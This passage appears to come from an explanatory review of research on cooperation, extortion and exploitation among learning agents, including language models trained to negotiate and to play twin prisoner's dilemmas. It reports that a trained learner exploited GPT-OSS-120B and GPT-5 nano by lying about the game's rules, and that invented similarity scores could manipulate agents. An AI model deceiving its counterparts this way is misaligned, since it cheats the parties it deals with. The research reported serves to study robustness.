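The evidence covers only one small game. The third stage was also less reliable with A2C, where some pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation but later fell back into mutual defection. The researchers searched over training settings for A2C and reported the best-performing ones, so a designer who skipped this search might see less cooperation.

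### Why the same adaptability invites extortion

The agents learn to cooperate because they are exploitable. If an agent did not adapt during an episode, its opponent would have nothing to gain by influencing it, and the pressure away from mutual defection would disappear. A designer who made the agent immune to influence might also lose the cooperation.

This is a problem when the opponent is a fixed extortioner. Weis and colleagues drew their random opponents from a range that includes such strategies, and the best response to them is to cooperate. A well-trained agent should therefore accept the extortioner's terms. In their game, an extortioner that cooperates 60% of the time after the agent cooperates would get 1.4 a round and leave the agent 0.2. With the standard payoffs, the extortioner would get 3.4 and the agent 1.8. Weis and colleagues showed that an agent trained only on fixed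 strategies gives in to an extortioner, but they did not report testing agents trained on the full mixed pool against one.

The agent could guarantee itself 1, so accepting 1.8 does not violate the standard of earning at least that minimum against any opponent. The agent is still exploited under the other two standards. The opponent's owner also has a reason to use a fixed extortioner, since it earns 3.4 against such an agent, while another cooperative learner earns only 3.

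Fixed cooperators probably do badly too, because agents in the mixed pool mostly defected once they recognised a fixed strategy that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

### Making extortion unprofitable

In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) looked for strategies that put pressure on the extortioner instead. They call a strategy unbending if an extortioner playing against it earns less whenever it demands a larger share. An extortioner that wants to maximise its payoff then does best by offering equal terms.

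For example, suppose a player uses generous tit-for-tat, always cooperating after cooperation and forgiving a third of defections. An extortioner that reciprocates with probability 0.9 earns 2.75 against this player. If it becomes greedier and lowers the probability to 0.6, it provokes more retaliation and earns only 2.33. With the payoffs used here, becoming greedier reduces the extortioner's earnings as long as the player forgives fewer than two thirds of defections.

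The table compares several strategies against both extortioners. The calculations use the standard payoffs and a long game.

| Strategy | Against the milder extortioner (0.9) | Extortioner earns | Against the greedier extortioner (0.6) | Extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.70 | 3.10 | 1.80 | 3.40 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.59 | 1.72 | 1.31 | 1.92 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.42 | 2.75 | 1.44 | 2.33 |
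| PSO Gambler | 1.96 | 2.18 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

PSO Gambler is a strategy that an optimisation algorithm found for the Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation payoff of 5. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting its partner. It cooperates about half the time after its partner exploits it, and 12% of the time after mutual defection. Its designers optimised it for score, but Chen and Fu found that it also resists extortion. In their population model, natural selection favours it over an extortioner with χ = 2 in any population of three or more players.

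In this game, an extortioner earns more against win-stay, lose-shift by being greedier. Chen and Fu prove that the strategy is unbending only if T + S is less than 2P, and here T + S is 4 while 2P is 2. The shaped Q-learner from 2008 would be no safer after settling on this strategy, and if it kept learning, it would have a reason to cooperate fully with the extortioner. An extortioner gains no advantage over tit-for-tat, but both players end up defecting.

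The other strategies also earn less by refusing to give in. Against the greedier extortioner, generous tit-for-tat earns 1.44, but it would have earned 1.80 by giving in. Refusing benefits it only if the extortioner lowers its demands in response. So a player that refuses to give in, like an extortioner, keeps its own strategy fixed and relies on the other player to learn.

When both players adapt, the outcome depends partly on how fast each one adapts. Press and Dyson studied a fixed extortioner against an adapting opponent, while Chen and Fu mainly studied an adapting extortioner against a fixed, unbending opponent. When Chen and Fu let both players adapt, the unbending player could still enforce fairness while learning quickly, as long as it remained partly unbending. They warn that a player may have trouble recognising extortion by an unfamiliar partner, or may give up resisting too soon.

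Experiments suggest that people are more likely to resist extortion if resisting could change their opponent's behaviour. In the experiment that McAvoy and colleagues used for comparison, people resisted an extortionate program. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

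The agents in the mixed pool had little opportunity to learn resistance. Half of their opponents never changed strategy, so refusing those opponents' terms could only lose reward. An agent would have a reason to hold out if some opponents started with an extortionate demand and lowered it during the episode when the agent refused. To tell these opponents from extortioners that never give way, the agent would have to refuse for a while and accept the lost reward.

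## Language models trained to negotiate without being exploited

The language models in the ShapeLLM experiments replied with a single word, so neither could mislead the other. In a negotiation, an agent also has to judge whether its partner is telling the truth. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models for negotiation games in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They wanted an agent that cooperates with willing partners and that greedy partners cannot exploit, even when those partners are trained against it.

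### Three games

The first game is the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt labels the moves A and B and does not name the game.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in every round. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players see all the values. At least one kind of item is worth more to one player than to the other. Both players state at the same time how many of each item they want. If the requests for an item add up to ten or less, each player gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, the players share the ten items in proportion to their requests. A player that asks for p items while the other asks for q therefore gets

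10 × p / max(10, p + q)

Trust-and-Split uses the same rule to divide ten coins but hides the values. Each player gets a private hand: rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so neither knows what the coins are worth to it until it learns the other's hand. Each player sends one message, and then both submit their requests at the same time. The game reveals the hands and requests before the next round, so a player can discover a lie only after the coins have been divided.

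The players do best together if they tell the truth and the winner takes all the coins. The winner gets 100 points and the loser 0, and since each player wins about half of the time, both average 50. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five. These are worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. The split rule gives these average payoffs per round:

| | Other concedes when its hand loses | Other always claims everything |
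|---|---|---|
| Agent concedes when its hand loses | agent 50, other 50 | agent 25, other 52.5 |
| Agent always claims everything | agent 52.5, other 25 | agent 27.5, other 27.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a weak temptation to defect, because a player that concedes loses 5 points and gives the other player 50. Tit-for-tat can therefore sustain cooperation whenever g is at least 1/10, compared with 1/3 in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game.

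### Greedy models and generous ones

Piche and colleagues first trained each model on its own game reward, using self-play and a version of GRPO adapted to several agents. The models were from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had four to eight billion parameters. All ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they started out more cooperative but lost this tendency during training. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly scored above the greedy level before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight to greedy play. Greedy pairs in Trust-and-Split usually told each other the truth about their hands, and then both claimed all the coins.

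An owner might want this kind of training for some tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach small models to protect the interests of the person they represent. In simulated job negotiations, the share of agreements that gave the worker their preferred workplace rose from 39% to about 70%. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with its own bargaining gains as the reward, and the model extracted more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4. But when two parties haggle over a price, one side's gain is mostly the other's loss, whereas in Trust-and-Split two greedy agents each earn 22.5 fewer points a round than they could by cooperating.

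Training on the sum of both players' rewards had the opposite result. Two such models earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum, but when one played a greedy model, it earned 17.5 and the greedy model earned 50.6. A cooperator that claimed every coin when it had the winning hand would have averaged 25, so these models probably gave coins away even when they valued them more. Giving the other player's payoff a weight of 1 thus leaves an agent exploitable in a game with conversation too. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had found the same weakness in small neural networks playing a negotiation game, where agents trained on summed rewards did not learn to retaliate.

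### Credit that depends on past treatment

To get reciprocity, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had introduced. It shapes opponents as LOLA does, but without simulating the opponent's next learning step. LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so LOLA is impractical for language models.

An action's advantage is the return that a player can expect after it, minus the average return from the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage for the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage with

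credit(t) = A(t) + β × g × B(t) × [g·A(t−1) + g²·A(t−2) + …]

- A(t) is the agent's own advantage in the present round.
- B(t) is the opponent's advantage in the present round. It is positive if the round is better than average for the opponent.
- The sum in brackets adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. It is positive if the agent has been doing better than average.
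- β sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0, only the agent's own advantage remains.

The added term is positive when B(t) and the sum in brackets have the same sign. If the agent has been doing well, the term raises its credit for actions that help the opponent and lowers its credit for actions that hurt the opponent. If the agent has been doing badly, the term does the reverse.

In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, suppose both players usually cooperate half the time, and count only each round's payoff. Each player then averages 2 per round. When the agent cooperates, it earns 0.5 less than this average and the opponent earns 1.5 more. Defecting has the opposite effect. With β = 1, g = 0.9 and a memory of one round, the credits are as follows.

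| Previous round | Agent's advantage in that round | Weight on opponent's present advantage | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| Agent cooperated, other defected | −2 | −1.62 | −2.93 | 2.93 |
| Agent defected, other cooperated | +2 | 1.62 | 1.93 | −1.93 |
| Both defected | −1 | −0.81 | −1.72 | 1.72 |

The agent gets positive credit for copying the opponent's last move, as in tit-for-tat. The third column works like the weight w on the other player's payoff, and cooperating still requires a weight above 1/3. Unlike w, this weight depends on how the agent has fared and becomes negative after the opponent defects.

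Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the opponent learns to maximise its own return and chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q-value). Such an opponent repeats a move more often if the move leads to better results for it. The agent can therefore encourage helpful moves by treating the opponent well afterwards, and discourage harmful ones by treating the opponent badly. The derivation ignores the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Duque and colleagues also prove that, under a restrictive assumption about how the policies are built, LOLA's update contains similar products of advantages.

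The formula resembles the Reciprocator's reward, which multiplies a balance of past favours by the agent's current influence on the other player. However, Advantage Alignment counts everything that has raised or lowered the agent's return, whether or not the opponent caused it, so the agent's own betrayal counts as a good round in the third row of the table.

At a Nash equilibrium, every action the players use has an advantage of zero, so the added term disappears. Duque and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, because the method does not disturb an equilibrium the players have reached. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the method does not help players leave it.

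### The group baseline and the buffer

Calculating an advantage requires an estimate of the average return. Researchers often train a second network to provide this estimate, but such networks tend to be unreliable for language models. GRPO instead averages the returns of several sampled replies, but sampling several at every turn of a ten-round game would require a number of games that grows exponentially with the number of turns.

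Piche and colleagues instead ran groups of complete games with the same random seed, so every game in a group had the same hands or values. An agent's advantage in a round is its discounted return from that round on, minus the average for the same round in the group's other games. If three games return 250, 300 and 350 points, the advantages are −75, 0 and 75. This keeps luck in the deal from counting as good or bad play. But the games diverge after the first round, so later comparisons also reflect the effects of earlier moves. All the words an agent produces in one turn, including its message and its request, get the same credit.

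The model played against itself. In half of the games, its opponent was an earlier version from a buffer of saved agents. Training changed only a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the model's size, so storing many versions took little memory. The buffer gave the agent opponents that behaved differently from its current version. Without that variety, both players can get stuck in mutual defection.

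### Results against cooperative and greedy agents

The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split. The last row follows from the split rule.

| Pairing | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards and summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
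| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Any player can guarantee itself 27.5 by always claiming everything, so the greedy agent exploits the Advantage Alignment agent even by the strictest of the three standards. But the loss is only 1.3 points a round. By these scores, if all opponents use one of these two agents, an owner earns more by choosing Advantage Alignment when about a tenth or more of the opponents also use it.

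The game's rules explain part of the loss. A player with the winning hand is supposed to claim all the coins, so a player reveals greed only by claiming them with the losing hand. An agent that plays tit-for-tat and starts with the losing hand therefore concedes to a greedy opponent, losing 5 points and giving the opponent an extra 50. If this happened once in every second ten-round game, the greedy agent would average 30.0, as it did. The tit-for-tat agent would average about 27.3, but it averaged less, so it probably also claimed too few coins in some rounds when it had the winning hand.

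Piche and colleagues give an example of the agent reciprocating. In round 6, the opponent had the losing hand but claimed all ten coins. In round 7, the agent had the losing hand and did the same. The opponent conceded in round 8, and the agent conceded in round 9.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent also learned tit-for-tat and lost to a permanent defector only in the first round. In Split No-Comm, two copies of the agent earned about 86% of the reward from full cooperation, and a permanent defector gained little from them. Piche and colleagues first described the agent's strategy in this game as close to grim trigger, but in a later example it returned to cooperation after retaliating for two rounds.

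Models trained on summed rewards, which cooperate unconditionally, did less well. The Advantage Alignment agent partly exploited them in Trust-and-Split. Its formula still credits the agent for its own payoff, and taking more from a partner that never retaliates brings no later loss. The agent trained only with copies and earlier versions of itself, so it may have had little experience with such partners.

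### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

Greedy models trained in self-play have not trained against the particular agent they meet. For a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze an agent and trained a new selfish learner against it, as Lerer and Peysakhovich had done in Coins.

One of the frozen agents was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. The learner learned to exploit it in Trust-and-Split, in part by lying about the rules. The learner claimed that its losing hand beat the other hand and asked for the larger share, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. The larger model's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not address whether its partner might be deceiving it.

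GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, was vulnerable to the same lie. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model began to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps, and the gap between their scores kept growing. Piche and colleagues ran this test only once because of its cost. They also set both OpenAI models to a low reasoning effort, and with more reasoning the models might have recognized a false claim about rock, paper and scissors. Both models date from 2025, so the tests do not show how current frontier models would do.

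When the frozen opponent was the Advantage Alignment agent, the learner came to cooperate and could not earn more than the agent. Cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat, and the learner found it by training only on its own reward. This is stronger evidence that the agent resists exploitation than its scores against ready-made greedy agents, because training rewarded the learner for finding an exploit.

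The test still does not provide a worst-case guarantee. Gradient training improves a strategy in small steps, so it can miss an exploit that a wider search would find, such as the one tree search found against POLA. Trust-and-Split also gives an opponent many possible messages to try. Piche and colleagues talked to the trained agents, describing hands in different ways, and found them robust, but this kind of check covers only the wordings that the testers think of.

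### Which parts matter

Piche and colleagues tested whether the buffer alone could produce cooperation by setting β to 0. In three runs, the agents did not learn cooperative strategies. Varied opponents were therefore not enough for these models, although Weis and colleagues had obtained cooperation without any shaping term from a pool that also contained random fixed strategies.

The value of β has to suit the game. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably led away from greedy play, which was 0.5 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split. Training tends to end in greedy play if β is too small. If it is too large, the agent can gain credit by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

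Duque and colleagues had seen a different effect of β in Commons Harvest, an apple-picking game for seven players. They tested five copies of each agent together with two greedy ones:

- At β = 0.5, most agents ate apples as fast as they could.
- At β = 1, agents guarded a bush, drove others away and picked its apples with some restraint.
- At β = 2, agents moved between bushes and left enough apples for regrowth. This brought the highest collective return in self-play, but greedy agents exploited it.

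The guarding agents scored highest in the test, at 1.63 on a scale where random play gets 0 and a trained exploiter gets 1. No other method scored above 0.94. Duque and colleagues picked the best agent from ten runs, so a typical agent may do worse. As with summed rewards, the setting that worked best when agents played copies of themselves was a poor choice against exploiters.

### Failed runs, hidden rewards and larger groups

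In Trust-and-Split, six of the eight training runs led to cooperation and two ended in greedy play. If the cooperative runs had earned 50 with their copies and the greedy runs 27.5, the average would be 44.4, so the greedy runs can explain most of the gap between 41.6 and the maximum. Split No-Comm also had two greedy runs, and one run in the Prisoner's Dilemma was unstable.

Piche and colleagues trace these failures to a technical fault in which the probabilities the model assigned to its words while playing drifted away from those the training program calculated for the same words. The mismatch led to bad updates, and the models increasingly failed to follow the required format. When they applied Advantage Alignment to a second model family, training diverged. An owner can detect a greedy or broken model before using it, but would have to plan for several training runs.

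The method also needs the opponent's advantages during training, and calculating these requires the opponent's rewards. In self-play the designer has both players' rewards, but another company would probably not share its agent's rewards. The trained agent can negotiate without them because it relies on what it sees in the game, but it could not use the same method to keep learning from real partners.

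The language models played only two-player games. With more players, the formula multiplies the agent's past advantages by the sum of all the others' present advantages. The agent's past return does not show who lowered it, so after a bad round the added term favours hurting any other player, including those who cooperated.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a larger group of small neural networks. In the simulation, companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk, which benefits everyone, and investors decide which companies to fund. The researchers made this spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise there was no clear dilemma. Agents trained on summed rewards failed to find the best joint outcome once there were more than two companies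 and two investors. Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high in the larger groups too and divided capital more equally among the companies.

The paper attributes this partly to a bias early in training. The network that estimates returns underestimates those of an improving agent, so the agent's past advantages are positive on average. This puts a positive weight on the other players' payoffs and steers the agents away from mutual defection. The bias fades as the estimates catch up. The language models would not get this early help, because advantages calculated from a group baseline average zero within the group. That may have contributed to their greedy runs.

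The investment results provide little evidence about exploitation. All the companies used one shared policy, and the experiment did not later add a company trained for its own profit to test whether it could leave the spending to the others.

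## A language model trained against copies of itself

Piche and colleagues trained each model on its own reward, and the models became greedy even in repeated games, where a partner could retaliate. In a one-shot game nobody can retaliate, but a selfish agent may still have a reason to cooperate if its opponent is so similar that both will probably make the same choice. Language models can easily meet such opponents, because many people and companies run the same model.

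For the August 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, against copies of itself on 32 one-shot dilemmas. If both players cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. In half of the prompts, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2.

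Every prompt described the other player as a copy of the model that was reading the same text. One prompt was about two market stalls that had to hold or slash their prices. Others disguised the dilemma as a trivial task, such as naming a colour, where a warm colour counted as cooperating. The prompts avoided words like "prisoner" and "defect", but Kimi still recognised the game.

### How the grading rewards defection

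The researchers trained the model with a variant of GRPO. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced it by its score minus the group's mean.

Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate and the temptation is 2. A cooperating answer faces 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, so it scores (7 − 8)/15 = −1/15. A defecting answer faces 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and scores 16/15. The mean score is 0.5, so training makes defecting more likely. The same happens with any other mix of cooperating and defecting answers.

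| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

In a group of n answers with k cooperators, a defector's total over all its games exceeds a cooperator's by

k(T − R) + (R − P) + (n − k)(P − S)

No term in this sum can be negative in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Here the sum is always 17, so defectors lead by 17/15, or about 1.13 points.

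A group of cooperators still earns more than a group of defectors, 1 point each compared with 0. When one answer switches to defecting, it gains 1 point and the other 15 lose a total of 2, but their loss does not lower its grade. Training converged after 70 steps. In the published samples for the market-stall prompt, the model held the price at steps 1 and 35 and slashed it at step 70.

In the discussion under the note, some readers objected that the method must be broken if it lowers the model's average reward. Others replied that the trained model would still do better than the original against any fixed opponent, which is what the method optimises. The grading is based on the naive learner's assumption that the opponent's choice is independent of the agent's own, although here the opponent is the same model.

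Other training methods have the same tendency. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) studies learners that estimate action values, such as Q-learners, in settings that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. It proves that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one in which each action is the best available given how the environment responds to that policy. If the opponent uses the same policy, only a Nash equilibrium meets this condition, which in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma means defection. Kimi's training does not estimate action values, so the theorem does not cover it directly. But the training also compares actions while holding the policy fixed, because all 16 answers come from the same version of the model.

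### Two views of the right choice

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two answers to whether an agent should defect against a copy of itself when the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. It recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice and defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect if it takes that action. It recommends cooperating, because the copy will probably make the same choice, and both get 3 if they cooperate but only 1 if they defect.

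The main attraction of evidential decision theory is that agents that follow it do better against close copies of themselves. Agents that follow causal decision theory have the advantage of not confusing good news with good effects. In a standard example, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Deciding not to smoke would be good news about one's genes but would not prevent cancer, yet evidential decision theory seems to recommend not smoking.

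Even on the evidential view, a language model should sometimes defect against its copy, because language models choose with some randomness. If a model already knows that it cooperates 90% of the time, its choice gives it no new evidence about its copy, so it should defect. If it considers every cooperation rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate of the copy's rate to 2/3 and defecting lowers it to 1/3. With the payoffs of the Kimi experiment and a temptation of 2, cooperating is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, while defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. With these payoffs, the model should cooperate only if it expects its copy to make the same choice more than three quarters of the time.

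The group grading resembles the case of a known rate because the mix of opponents is already set when the training compares two answers. Several readers of the note argued that, under this grading, even theories that usually favour cooperating with copies would favour defecting.

### The effect on Kimi's stated views

The training also changed Kimi's answers to general questions about decision theory. When the researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, it chose causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. They also tested it on 130 questions from DTBench, which measures models' attitudes to decision theory. Kimi switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory on 24 questions, and switched the other way on 2. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the game used in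 training.

The size of the effect depended on the question. Kimi never described cooperating with a twin as irrational before training, but did so in 18 of 20 trials afterwards. When a question mentioned that most users of the online forum LessWrong reject the causal answer to a well-known puzzle, the share of answers favouring causal decision theory rose only from 12% to 25%.

The researchers present this as a demonstration that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment and chose settings that made the effect easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games that closely resemble this one. More varied training with several agents might push models towards causal reasoning less strongly, but models might receive much more of that training. Later training might also easily reverse the change.

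Two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, show no sign of such a shift. Each chose functional decision theory in all 100 of its trials. This theory treats copies as running the same decision procedure and usually favours cooperation between them. Either these models have had little training of this kind, or other parts of their training outweigh it.

### Rewards that favour cooperating with copies

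One remedy is to score each answer against an identical answer. Cooperating then always earns 1 and defecting 0, so in a group with 8 cooperators, each cooperator scores 0.5 above the mean. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a setup with the same effect, in which both copies use the same random draw and so always choose the same action.

A reply under the Kimi note suggests another option, which is to reward a team's total payoff. In a group with 8 cooperators and a temptation of 2, cooperating answers would then score 22/15 and defecting answers 8/15.

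This would not produce full cooperation in the half of Kimi's prompts where the temptation was 10. In those prompts, one cooperator and one defector get 9 points between them, while two cooperators get only 2. The expected total is highest when each copy cooperates with probability 9/16, or about 56%.

The same problem affects a remedy in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*. The researchers suggest that a model could follow the policy it would want all its copies to follow, and expect this to produce full cooperation in their experiment. It would do so only on the prompts with the lower temptation. When the temptation is 4, the best policy is to cooperate 75% of the time. The researchers recognise this difficulty and suggest giving the model a random-number tool, because it may not be able to randomise reliably by itself.

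None of these rewards teaches an agent to check who its opponent is. Every opponent in training is a copy, so a model that cooperates with everyone can get the full reward. If it cooperated with a defector that falsely claimed to be a copy, it would lose 1 point when it could have guaranteed itself 0.

### When the opponent only resembles a copy

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple model of how similar an opponent must be before cooperating is worthwhile. The opponent copies the agent's choice with probability b and otherwise defects. Under the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 3b and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold for b is again 1/3. With Kimi's payoffs and a temptation of 2, the threshold is 1/2.

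Kundu and colleagues also told nine language models how similar their opponent was, on a scale from 0 to 100%, before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six, including Kimi K2.6 without the extra training, defected at 0% and cooperated fully once similarity reached between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, but stopped cooperating at higher similarity.

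The models were poor at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use invented scores to manipulate agents. An agent that cooperates because of such a score is as easy to exploit as one that always cooperates.

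If the signal is reliable, similarity can protect an agent as well as encourage cooperation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) gives an example with the standard payoffs. Each player chooses a threshold, then sees the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. The player cooperates if this number is no higher than its own threshold. If both choose 1, they always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time and its opponent defects 10% of the time. The player that lowered its threshold gains 0.2 points by defecting more but loses 0.3 because its opponent also defects more, so it averages 2.9 points instead of 3.

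Agents still have to learn such policies, and in the paper's experiments, neural networks that started from random policies and learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting against each other. Networks that were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to respond selfishly to random policies reached partial cooperation. This pretraining addresses both of a designer's goals, cooperating with similar agents and avoiding exploitation by others, as long as opponents cannot fake similarity.

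An agent could also inspect its opponent's source code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates only if the opponent's program is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but even a trivial difference in the code makes it defect. A more flexible program cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that prove facts about each other's code, which lets them cooperate without being identical or exploitable. These methods are hard to apply to neural networks, because one network would have to take in another at least as large as itself.

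### Changing the game instead of the reward

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, left the models unchanged and altered the games. They tested six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four dilemmas, and told each to maximise its own points. In the unaltered one-shot games, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then added four mechanisms:

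- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and can see how a new partner behaved before. In one version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose their move according to a public plan.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on their moves.

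Under mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, a good mediator would cooperate for both players if both delegated, and defect on behalf of a player who delegated alone. Delegating would never be worse than defecting, and it would earn 3 instead of 1 if the other player also delegated. A good contract might require anyone who defects on a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator would then earn 2 instead of 4, and cooperating with a defector would earn 2 instead of 0, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player did.

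Tewolde and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated selection over 1,000 steps, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Score with all models equally common | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | not tested |
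| Reputation, simple version | 32% | not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain cooperation between rational players, but the models used some of these mechanisms much better than others. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so a good record brought little benefit. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

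A high average can hide an unequal division of the gains. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in this setting, though the problem mostly disappeared as selection removed the models that occasionally defected.

In a rough comparison by Kundu and colleagues, similarity scores based on moral or personality tests recovered about 72% of the gain from cooperation, slightly more than mediation did. Scores based on a difficult knowledge exam recovered only about 2%, because the models' answers differed so much that the models hardly cooperated. Cooperation based on similarity also depends on models treating their own choice as evidence about their opponent's, and Kimi's training discouraged this reasoning. Contracts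 and mediation do not require it, because they make cooperation worthwhile for a causal reasoner too.

Tewolde and colleagues argue that prosocial prompts and fine-tuning work only if users and companies are willing to deploy cooperative agents. Without a mechanism, selection favours whoever deploys a selfish agent. Like the payoff-sharing contracts of Willis and colleagues, a mechanism gives the opponent a reason to cooperate, so owners have less reason to replace a cooperative agent with a selfish one. But contracts need someone to enforce the payments, and mediation needs a third party that both sides trust. A designer who controls only one agent can change its training reward without anyone else's consent, but cannot make an opponent sign a contract or use a mediator.

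## Learners with guarantees against any opponent

Most of the agents described so far are designed for opponents that learn, reciprocate or resemble them. Other research studies learners with guarantees that hold whatever the opponent does. These learners train on the game reward, and the guarantee is a limit on their regret.

### Regret and the temptation to defect

An agent's regret is the total payoff that the best single action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made, minus the total that the agent earned:

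regret = max over a of [u(a, b₁) + … + u(a, bₙ)] − [u(a₁, b₁) + … + u(aₙ, bₙ)]

Here u is the agent's payoff, and aₜ and bₜ are the two players' moves in round t. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero no matter what the opponent does.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews several learning algorithms with guarantees against any opponent. One of the best known is exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights. It tracks what each action would have earned so far and makes an action exponentially more likely as that total grows. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its average regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n).

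In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Always defecting is therefore the best single action in hindsight, and each time the agent cooperates, it adds 1 to its regret. Over 10,000 rounds, exponential weights has a regret bound of about 0.067 per round, so an agent using it can cooperate in at most about 7% of rounds on average.

This makes the agent safe from the sucker's payoff. Against a permanent defector it averages at least 0.93. In any game, a no-regret learner eventually averages at least the payoff it could have guaranteed itself, which is the strictest of the three standards of exploitation. But an agent that always defects has no regret, and this agent gives in completely to the temptation to defect. It defects against unconditional cooperators for nearly 4 a round, and against tit-for-tat it ends up with about 1 when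 it could have had 3.

### Counting the opponent's reaction

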